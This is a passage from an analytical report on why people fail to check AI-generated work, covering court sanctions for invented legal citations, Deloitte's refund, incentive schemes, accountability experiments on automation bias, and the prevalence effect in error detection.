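A penalty also can't deter a lawyer who has never heard that AI invents cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that the tools could be wrong. Ninety per cent of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices, where a lawyer may have no colleague to warn them. Small practices dominate the American profession, so these figures don't show that their lawyers are more careless.

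Ignorance of the risk is becoming a less convincing explanation for filing unchecked AI output. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that in February 2026 a federal appeals court pointed to years of news stories, training sessions and warnings from judges. Some lawyers plainly knew the risk. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes one who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 over false quotations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports on an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to cite non-existent cases again, then cited more of them at the end of the next sentence.

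Warning people about an AI tool's weaknesses seems to encourage checking, but not reliably. In a Boston University experiment described in the same article, students who had been warned that ChatGPT misrepresents academic sources were more likely to check its summaries of them. A similar warning about complex mathematics made no significant difference, partly because some students already trusted its maths and some felt short of time.

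The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked everything, or how many false citations went unnoticed. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it. In scientific publishing, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings from before and after a well-publicised sanction would test deterrence far better than a list of people who got caught.

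The recent decline in the database is just as hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Some of the fall probably reflects delays in recording cases. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government reported at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added the extra cases later, and he will probably add more to the latest quarters too.

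If the decline is real, deterrence may not be the cause. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. The errors may also have become harder to spot. The appeals court that rejected ignorance as an excuse said false quotations from real cases were now a common form of the problem. A lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but to find a false quotation she has to open the decision and search it.

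### Deloitte's partial refund

A company can lose money over errors in its work, as Deloitte Australia did with a report for which the government had agreed to pay A$440,000. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the report contained three non-existent academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. Correspondence from the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, shows that officials passed on the journalist's enquiry and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

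Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. Checking would cost much less, since looking up a hundred references at five minutes each takes just over eight hours, or about A$4,200 even at A$500 an hour.

But the firm paid the refund, and it is unclear whether anyone who approved the report lost anything. If the firm absorbs the whole loss, L is still zero for the reviewer. Other organizations have put the loss on the individual. Axios notes that a reporter who covered AI lost his job in 2026 for publishing quotations an AI system had invented. The court that ordered the AI subcommittee's chair to pay $2,500 personally did not sanction his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

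The refund had modest visible consequences. Deloitte issued a corrected version without the false references. The department stood by the report's main recommendations and said that future consultancy contracts might include stricter rules on AI, according to SightsIn Plus, a business news site. Public accounts do not make clear whether Deloitte changed its own checking. The embarrassment also did not prevent a similar failure at KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals, which Hale described in June 2026 in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*.

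### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also backfire. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents picked up their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late pick-ups there roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped.

The usual explanation, summarised by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and displaced their sense of obligation. Alternatively, parents may have worried about what the centre would do if they were late, then learned that the worst outcome was a small charge.

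The same thing could happen with checking. If an error would lose the analyst 2,400 minutes and her conscience adds the equivalent of another 600, she would check for up to 23 minutes. Suppose her firm adds a fine equivalent to 300 minutes, and she comes to see errors as something she pays for, so the conscience term falls by half. The fine has raised L, but she will now check for only about 18 minutes.

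Oregon's Court of Appeals has settled on sanctions of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or misstatement of the law, according to the legal news site Law & Crime. In a later case, these amounts would have added up to at least $16,500, but the judges capped the sanction at $10,000.

The lawyer with ten citations spends $15 of her time looking up each one. If 6.57% are false and the court catches half of those, each lookup she skips adds an average of about $16 to her fines. With an AI that gets only 1% of citations wrong, that figure falls to $2.50, and paying the fines would be cheaper than checking. Once her fine reaches the cap, further false citations don't increase it.

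There is no good evidence that lawyers treat fines as prices, and a public rebuke from a court is much more unpleasant than a day-care fine. Fines don't always act as prices even for parents. A French city that later fined parents for lateness did not see the rise in late pickups that the Israeli centres had. It involved parents in designing the fine, explained how lateness affected the staff, and kept the power to exclude a child. An employer could also tell reviewers who gets hurt when they miss an error, and avoid suggesting that a deduction from pay settles the matter.

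### Hiding the error

Heavy penalties may also give people a reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose the analyst realises a week after signing that the 14% was wrong. If she reports it, she loses D. If she says nothing, she loses H, but only if someone finds out, which has probability q. Considering only her own interests, she will stay silent when

q × H < D

If a firm imposes a loss of 2,400 minutes for any serious error and has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden one, an employee loses an average of 480 minutes by hiding an error and the full 2,400 by reporting it. Doubling the penalty widens the gap, to 960 against 4,800. Reporting is the better choice for the employee only if the penalty for a reported error is less than a fifth of the penalty for a hidden one.

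Courts already show leniency to lawyers who take responsibility for AI errors. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reports a review of 23 cases in which judges often noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to a lighter sanction. In Delaware, a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

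Many lawyers still hide the problem. In the $110,000 Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law they were cited to support, which the court called a cover-up. The AI subcommittee's chair revised his false quotations by removing the quotation marks, and a Colorado lawyer blamed an intern.

Heavy penalties may encourage concealment, though these cases don't prove it. The lawyers in *Mata* defended their fake opinions before any AI sanction had become famous, and embarrassment alone may be enough to make people hide a mistake. Employers should still worry about this, since most employees in the Melbourne survey had at some point avoided revealing their use of AI. A reviewer who doesn't know that AI wrote a draft has less reason to look for invented sources. Punishing people for using AI, rather than for failing to check its output, would probably make concealment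 more common.

### Paying people to find errors

*The Verification Shift* (2026), a one-page paper from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation at the University of Hong Kong, argues that employers must give people incentives to verify AI output. It warns that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will approve output without checking it, and that those who face no consequences for errors will direct their attention elsewhere. It also recommends having experienced staff check the outputs where errors would do the most damage, instead of leaving verification to juniors.

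The paper's main remedy is to hold reviewers accountable when errors they missed come to light. This assumes that important errors eventually surface through rework, client complaints or failed audits. Some do, but the Deloitte report's false references surfaced because an academic happened to know the literature. The paper offers no data, so it doesn't show how well its proposals would work.

A more direct reward is a bounty, b, for each error a reviewer finds. She then checks when

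p × d × (t × L + b) > c

If an AI output has a 3% chance of containing a serious error and the analyst has a 70% chance of finding it, checking is worth about 10 minutes of her time without a bounty. To get her to do a 20-minute check, the firm would have to pay her the equivalent of about eight hours' work for each serious error she found. If a better AI system cut the error rate to 0.3%, the bounty would have to rise to nearly 19 working days' pay.

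Bounties are also easy to game. If the firm pays $20 for any error, the analyst can earn $40 in a minute by finding two misplaced commas, while checking the sales figure takes 10 minutes and earns her 42 cents on average. The firm would have to pay much more for serious errors, and someone would have to decide which errors were serious. If she also writes the instructions for the AI, she could earn more by writing them badly and then reporting the resulting mistakes.

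False alarms are another problem, especially if reviewers use AI to look for errors. Liu and colleagues put false citations into excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4%, but its overall score, which also counts false alarms, implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary work, so an even larger share of warnings would probably be wrong there. A firm that paid for every warning would therefore pay for many false alarms.

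Courts avoid much of this by ordering payment only for confirmed findings. After deciding that a lawyer's citations were false, a New York judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An office has no natural opponent with a reason to look for errors, but a firm could imitate one by asking a different team to challenge important reports.

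Employers can also include checking in performance appraisals. If a manager counts completed checks, reviewers can fake them, just as they can when auditors look at logs. If the manager counts the drafts sent back, reviewers can object to every draft. Deducting credit for mistaken objections would help. Suppose a reviewer earns credit for 60 minutes' work when she finds a confirmed serious error and loses 10 minutes' credit when she objects by mistake. She can then expect to gain from objecting only if she thinks the chance of a serious error is above one in seven. If 3% of drafts had serious errors, a reviewer who objected to every draft would lose an average of about eight minutes' credit per draft.

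That score also has a weakness, because a reviewer who never objects never loses a point. It rewards good judgement about when to object, but she still needs enough credit for finding errors to make looking for them worthwhile.

Apparently no workplace trial has shown that bounties or appraisal scores like these make people catch more errors in AI output. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that paid for correct answers, such as the mazes with a 50-cent bonus and Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which combined pay with feedback. The researchers knew every answer in advance, so they could pay for accuracy. An employer usually doesn't know which drafts contain errors, so it can pay only for errors that somebody finds.

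## Accountability

Accountability means expecting to have to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. A penalty works only if someone discovers the error, but accountability could work earlier. A reviewer who knows that her manager will ask how she checked a report may think about her answer while she can still compare the report with the accounts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But telling people that they are accountable has reduced errors in some experiments and made no detectable difference in others.

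### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

People often use "responsibility", "accountability", "liability" and "blame" as if they meant the same thing. Suppose the retail report reaches the client with the wrong sales growth in it. The analyst was responsible for checking the report because that was her task. She is accountable if her manager can ask how she checked it and reward or punish her for the answer. Her firm is liable if it has to compensate the client. Blame is the judgement, fair or not, that someone is at fault. The client might blame the analyst, her firm or the company that made the AI system.

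Responsibility for checking AI output and accountability for its errors don't always fall on the same person. Deloitte Australia bore the financial cost of its faulty report, whoever was responsible for checking it. An analyst whose manager never asks about her checks is responsible for doing them but has very little accountability.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. An employer who tells an analyst "you are accountable for this report" has specified only who must answer. The analyst still doesn't know who will ask about the report, or whether they will care most about the accuracy of the figures, the checks she made or how quickly she finished.

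A manager can ask an analyst how she checked an AI's output. Like an audit of her conduct, these questions give her an incentive to check that does not weaken as the AI improves. Asking takes less time than an audit because the analyst supplies the evidence herself, but this also makes it easier for her to mislead the manager.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how accountability affects judgements and choices, and found that it can weaken a bias, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. It is most likely to make people question their own thinking if they learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience will judge how they reached their conclusion and not only how things turned out. In an interview with Government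 Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

The timing of accountability matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. If the manager tells the analyst, before she opens the draft, that he will ask about the sales figures, she can check them against the accounts. If he tells her after she has signed, she may instead look for reasons why 14% could be right.

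People who don't know their audience's views can't please it just by agreeing. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know what their audience thinks, and have no earlier position to defend, will simply adopt a view the audience will accept. People who don't know have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. An analyst whose manager is enthusiastic about the AI system can satisfy him by approving its drafts quickly. If she doesn't know what he thinks of it, her safest course is to check whether each draft is right.

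This condition is hard to meet at work, where people usually know what their boss wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, instead of the most accurate information. NaviHealth's case managers were accountable for keeping patients' stays close to the algorithm's prediction, which gave them little reason to question it.

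Judging the process matters because outcomes depend partly on luck. If 3% of drafts contain a serious error, an analyst who signs 20 without checking any has a 54% chance of a perfect record, and would then look better than a careful colleague who missed one obscure error. People who answer only for outcomes may also learn to manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company.

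Under process accountability, people may put their effort into looking rigorous, so Tetlock and Mellers see a case for judging both process and outcome. A manager could ask the analyst to show how she checked two figures, then look up those figures himself.

### Four experiments with automated aids

Most of the research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed concerned human judgement without a machine's advice. At least four experiments have tested whether accountability reduces errors when people have an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and Mosier and colleagues (1998) used simulated flights. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) used a simulated combat task, and *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) used a task in which people selected job applicants.

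| Experiment | Participants | Accountability | Main measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Students with an automated flight aid | For overall performance or for accurate decisions | Omission and commission errors | Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias |
| Mosier and colleagues | Pilots used to computerised cockpits | Demands that the researchers imposed | Errors and double-checking | The demands had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors |
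| Shah and Bliss | 52 undergraduates with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable | Some participants were accountable and others were not | Identification errors | People made more errors with the 60% aid, but not if they were accountable |
| Kupfer and colleagues | 93 people, mostly students, with AI ratings of applicants | A message about their responsibility and a promise of questions afterwards | Time, clicks, pages opened and correct choices | No significant increase in checking or in correct choices |

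The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues measured checking most directly. Participants imagined they were recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had built three errors into the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening individual applicants' pages.

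One group read only how the dashboard worked. Another group also read that similar systems had made errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. The responsibility group instead read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that the decision was theirs, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

For the first job, the group with the error warning opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed applicant pages, compared with 10.5 for the responsibility group and 8.3 for the group with neither message. For the second job, the warned group spent about twice as long reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot as the group with neither message. The responsibility group showed no significant increase for either job.

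These results do not show that accountability is useless, or even that it works less well than a warning. The responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the group with neither message, with a margin of error from about four fewer to eight more. The warning group opened about seven more, with a margin of error from just under one to 13, so the two ranges overlap a great deal. The warning also made a significant difference on only four of the 18 measures of checking.

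The warning did not significantly improve people's choices either. Every group averaged more than four correct applicants out of five, so there was little room to improve. People who opened more pages tended to choose better, though they may also have been more capable or more interested in the task.

The responsibility group was more likely to say that it had checked the ratings out of a sense of responsibility, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the group with neither message. Yet the logs show no clear increase in checking. An employer who evaluated an accountability policy by questionnaire could therefore easily overestimate its effect.

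### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that accountability gives people little motive to check a system they think is almost never wrong. Accountability raises the chance that a missed error gets traced to the reviewer, or her loss if it does, but the inequality still multiplies both by her chance of finding an error. Suppose accountability doubles the analyst's chance of having to answer for a missed error, from 20% to 40%. If she believes one draft in ten contains a serious error, the value of a check rises from 34 minutes of her time to 67. If she believes only one in 200 does, it rises from less than 2 minutes to about 3.

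This explanation fits the combat task, in which accountability helped most with an aid that was wrong 40% of the time. It also fits the applicant experiment, because the responsibility group had read nothing about the dashboard's mistakes. It may fit Skitka's flight experiment too, since she had warned participants in her baseline experiment that the aid could fail. A good test would give some reviewers an error warning, some an accountability message, some both and some neither. If the explanation is right, the two messages together should increase checking by more than the sum of their separate effects.

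That explanation fits the pilots less well, because they presumably knew that automation can fail. Professional pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. Participants in any experiment may also expect the researcher to judge them. Kupfer and colleagues note that Skitka's group had found responsibility hard to manipulate for this reason. If the comparison group already feels accountable, an experiment will understate the effect of accountability.

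Perhaps automation bias depends on whether people feel accountable, regardless of what they have been told. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to the bias. But feelings of accountability are hard to separate from character. A conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and double-check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. In addition, the researchers in Mosier's study found this pattern only when they went back over the data after the main comparison had shown nothing.

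People might also check AI outputs more carefully when they have a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the four studies in its collection that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the studies that did find the bias used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice. However, the experts also knew more about the tasks, which might explain the difference, although the radiologists who accepted wrong grades for mammograms were experts too.

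When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An analyst who sincerely remembers checking the sales figure may likewise be wrong, so notes she made at the time are better evidence than her later account.

### Expecting a challenge from outside

Workers often don't know what clients and other outsiders will question, so these people can provide the kind of audience that a familiar manager can't. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They found that people checked AI drafts when they expected to have to defend them to clients or meet a professional standard. The researchers call the effort of making a draft defensible before it leaves the firm "release work".

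A librarian at a Kenyan legal practice used official publications and the government printers to check whether Parliament had changed the law. The partner told staff to treat AI as a starting point and go back to the statutes. A sales and marketing lead reported having to find sources to defend even answers that seemed right, because the AI's links often led nowhere.

Looking for sources to defend an answer is not quite the same as checking it, because someone who has already accepted the answer may stop at the first page that supports it, as Tetlock's work on prior commitments would predict. The librarian's task was better designed because she had to find out what the current law was, whatever the answer turned out to be.

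The interviews took place between July and October 2023, when AI tools made more mistakes than they do now, and they rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Abdulhamid and colleagues also recruited only regular users of AI, most of whom dealt with clients. Twelve of the 27 owned or had founded their business. An owner who loses a client bears most of that loss personally, so her incentive to check is much closer to the firm's than an employed analyst's is. Challenges from outsiders might therefore prompt less checking in a large company, unless the person who approved the draft has to face the client.

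### Sharing the check

Accountability can weaken when people share it, so a second reviewer may not be much of a safeguard. Skitka also compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights, and Kupfer and colleagues report that both were equally prone to automation bias. In Skitka's baseline experiment, students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce. If two people's lapses were unrelated, a pair would miss only about 17%. The lack of such an improvement suggests that the partners relied on the aid in the same way, or on each other.

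Explaining automation bias to participants worked better than adding a person. Participants who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the aid's advice performed better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

The inequality shows how a second signature could reduce checking. In the original example, a 10-minute check was barely worth the analyst's time. If a colleague also signs the report and they would split the loss from a missed error equally, the check is worth only about 5 minutes of her time, even if she is sure he won't check. If she expects him to catch 70% of the errors, it is worth about a minute and a half. He can reason the same way, so neither of them checks.

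Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors independently would catch 91% between them. But if each relaxes and catches only 45%, the pair catches about 70%, the same as one careful reviewer. A firm can reduce this risk by making one of them accountable for the figures and the other for something else, such as omissions.

People may also share accountability with the AI system. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG gave human resources and finance managers the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors, and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, or from a human employee called Alex.

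BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) misleadingly describes the experiment by Wiles and colleagues as a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when they thought of the AI as an employee. Although 1,261 managers answered an initial survey, Wiles and colleagues included only 813 of them in their analysis of the experiment and found no significant average effect on any main outcome.

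The effect appeared only among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organization or workflow charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. In this group, managers who read about ALEX-3 scored about 16% lower on a measure combining errors found with false alarms than managers who read about an AI tool. The ALEX-3 readers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability for the documents to themselves and 8 more to the AI than the others did, when dividing it among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI.

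These differences are plausible but uncertain. If 23% of the managers in the final analysis also worked in such organizations, only about 60 of them saw each version of the instructions. Organizations that chose to list AI agents may also differ from others in relevant ways, though company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern.

Managers in this group who had read about ALEX-3 were also more likely to ask for another reviewer, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. The request was often sensible, because the experiment paid managers for asking if they had found fewer than half the errors, and these managers had found only about three in ten. But passing the documents on helps only if the next person checks them.

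The catch rate was low even without the AI employee. Managers who had no AI agents on their charts and read that they had used an AI tool found about 42% of the errors. Reviewing all five documents would have left them an average of four minutes for each, so the time limit may have mattered more than who they thought had written the drafts.

Workplace language can hide who is accountable. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company that named its agent Kevin and responds to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. The company can't penalize Kevin, so if its manager feels less accountable, nobody else takes on the responsibility she gives up. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says every agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

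### Blame without control

A named owner may be blamed for things she could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organizations behind it.

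One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many people blamed the operators, who had failed to realise that a valve was stuck open. But a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators were responsible for the plant but lacked information they needed to run it safely.

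Elish's concern is compatible with the finding that some managers shift accountability to the AI. A manager may feel that errors are the AI's fault, check its work less carefully as a result, and still lose her job when an error reaches a client.

An employer could argue that reviewers should be accountable if they have enough time to check, access to the evidence and the authority to stop an output. Courts can reasonably sanction a lawyer for an invented citation because she can look up the case and decline to file the document. But if a firm gives analysts 15 minutes for a check that needs an hour, holding them accountable for every error would punish them for the firm's decision about workload.

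It would also be a poor incentive. Suppose a hurried 15-minute check finds only 20% of errors instead of 70%. At the original 3% error rate, that check is worth about 3 minutes to the analyst. Even if the firm tripled what she loses when someone traces an error to her, it would be worth less than 9 minutes, so she would still skip it. She might protect herself in other ways, such as adding disclaimers or refusing to use the AI at all. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability can make people avoid risk and ambiguity indiscriminately.

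Authority is the hardest of these conditions to judge from outside. An analyst may have a button that rejects a draft, but if her manager complains whenever she delays a report, she can't use it freely. Her employer could judge how much authority she has by looking at what happened to the last few people who stopped a report, especially those whose suspicions proved wrong.

Accountability might lead to better conditions for review, because reviewers who expect to answer for errors have a reason to demand more time. Whether they get it depends on their bargaining power. A senior lawyer can refuse to sign a document she hasn't had time to read, but a junior analyst may fear losing her job if she does the same. The employer also has a reason to resist, since putting a reviewer's name on a report costs almost nothing, while giving that reviewer more time reduces the savings from using AI.

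The people who set reviewers' workloads should also be accountable. A manager who plans to send 160 reports a week to analysts who have time to check 40 could be required to justify that plan, before it starts, to someone outside his department who does not share his output targets.

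## The visibility of errors

A manager can tell an analyst that errors matter, but the analyst judges mostly from experience how likely errors are (p in the inequality) and how likely a check is to find them (d). Experience is a poor guide to both if she never hears about most errors.

Suppose 3% of AI drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer's checks find 70% of these errors. If she carefully checks 40 drafts, she has a 43% chance of finding no serious errors. She may conclude that the AI is almost always right and stop checking, after which she will find no errors. She may also overestimate the share of errors her checks find, because she knows about the errors she caught but not the ones she missed.

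### Why errors stay hidden

Reviewers may be unaware of errors because the errors are rare, hard to recognise or slow to have visible effects, or because nobody tells the reviewers about them. These problems can occur separately. The three errors below could be equally common, but a reviewer would learn very different amounts from them.

| Error | How easy it is to recognise | When its effects appear | Whether the reviewer hears |
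|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code that crashes | Obvious when the code runs | Within seconds | Almost always |
| The wrong sales growth in the retail report | Easy with the accounts open, hard without them | Perhaps a year later | Only if someone traces the error and tells her |
| A biased shortlist of job applicants | Hard to see in any one shortlist | Perhaps never | Rarely |

A programmer soon learns how often AI-written code crashes, because crashes are easy to see. But code with a security hole may run for years without apparent problems, so the same programmer could know little about how often the AI makes security mistakes.

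If a client finds a wrong sales figure a year after an analyst signed the report, the analyst may have signed nearly 3,000 more reports since, at 12 a day. She may also have changed jobs. If she hasn't, a colleague might quietly correct the figure to spare her embarrassment, and she would go on thinking that her checks were working.

The recruiter with the biased shortlist is in the worst position because she can see how well the people she hired do their jobs, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. She won't learn much by waiting for complaints, so her employer would have to compare selection rates across many shortlists or interview a random sample of the people the AI rejected.

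*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models make some errors harder to recognise because they state false information as fluently and confidently as true information. Experts caught larger errors more often in *EduPanel* (2026), where they reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, and they also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

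Obvious errors can still go uncorrected. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* describes journalists, including professionals, who filmed AI-written scripts without removing phrases that the AI had plainly made up.

### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

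Professionals also show the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. They found weapons more reliably in the fourth set, where weapons were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening service. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work but 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity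 may not explain the whole difference, since people may concentrate harder when reviewing images for a study than in their normal work.

People's ability to spot a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who often corrects clumsy sentences may therefore be no more alert to a rare error, such as the omission of a lawsuit.

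The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals showed about the same effect as novices. The true effect may be smaller than the published one, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

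Needing more evidence to object to a draft can be sensible when errors are rarer. Suppose a sales figure looks slightly odd, and figures that odd are ten times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If a tenth of drafts are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is 53%. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is only 9%. An analyst who objects only when an error is more likely than not would stop the draft in the first case and approve the same draft in the second. Approving it is a mistake if opening the accounts takes ten minutes and an error costs the firm 24,000, because even a 9% chance of an error then justifies checking.

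In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because mind wandering should make people worse at telling targets from other things, not just slower to report them. Both may happen, perhaps in different tasks. In some experiments people also seem to press the "nothing there" button out of habit, and they catch many of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer. An employer could cheaply give reviewers the same chance by holding approved drafts for a minute before sending them.

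### Are people just not trying?

The prevalence effect lowers d even for people who are checking. The radiologists looked at the mammograms and had strong professional reasons to find cancer, so a lack of incentive doesn't explain the effect. The inequality describes a different problem, in which a reviewer who thinks errors are rare has less reason to check and might miss them because she has chosen not to look.

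Incentives still make some difference. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards for finding rare targets reduced the effect, but rarity had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people also missed fewer rare targets when they cared more about the task. An employer could therefore use a bonus to prevent some of the misses caused by rarity, but probably not all of them.

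Adding reviewers does not always help either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give. A firm would do better to let any one reviewer stop a draft, although reviewers who see the same mostly correct work tend to miss the same errors.

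In almost all of this research, people search pictures for seconds at a time. If the analyst opens the accounts and compares the two figures, she can see that 14% differs from 4%, however rare such errors are. The prevalence effect probably matters more when she skims a draft for anything suspicious or decides which figures to look up. An employer could limit the effect by specifying in advance which figures to compare, such as every growth rate in the summary, so that checking doesn't depend on whether a number looks odd.

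### When a more accurate AI still reduces harm

When an AI makes fewer errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. The remaining errors may also be subtler. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output could therefore take more resources, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean more harm. The number of errors that get past the reviewer is

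escaped errors = N × e × (1 − catch rate)

where N is the number of outputs and e is the share that contain an error. If the analyst's firm produces 1,000 drafts, 3% of them are wrong and she catches 70%, nine errors escape. If a better AI cuts the error rate to 2% and her catch rate falls to 50%, ten escape, so the improvement has made things slightly worse. But if the error rate falls to 0.3%, only three errors can escape even if she catches none of them.

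If a reviewer misses 30% of an AI's errors and a new AI makes less than 30% as many, fewer errors will get through than before, even if the reviewer stops checking. More errors can get through only if the improvement in accuracy is smaller than this.

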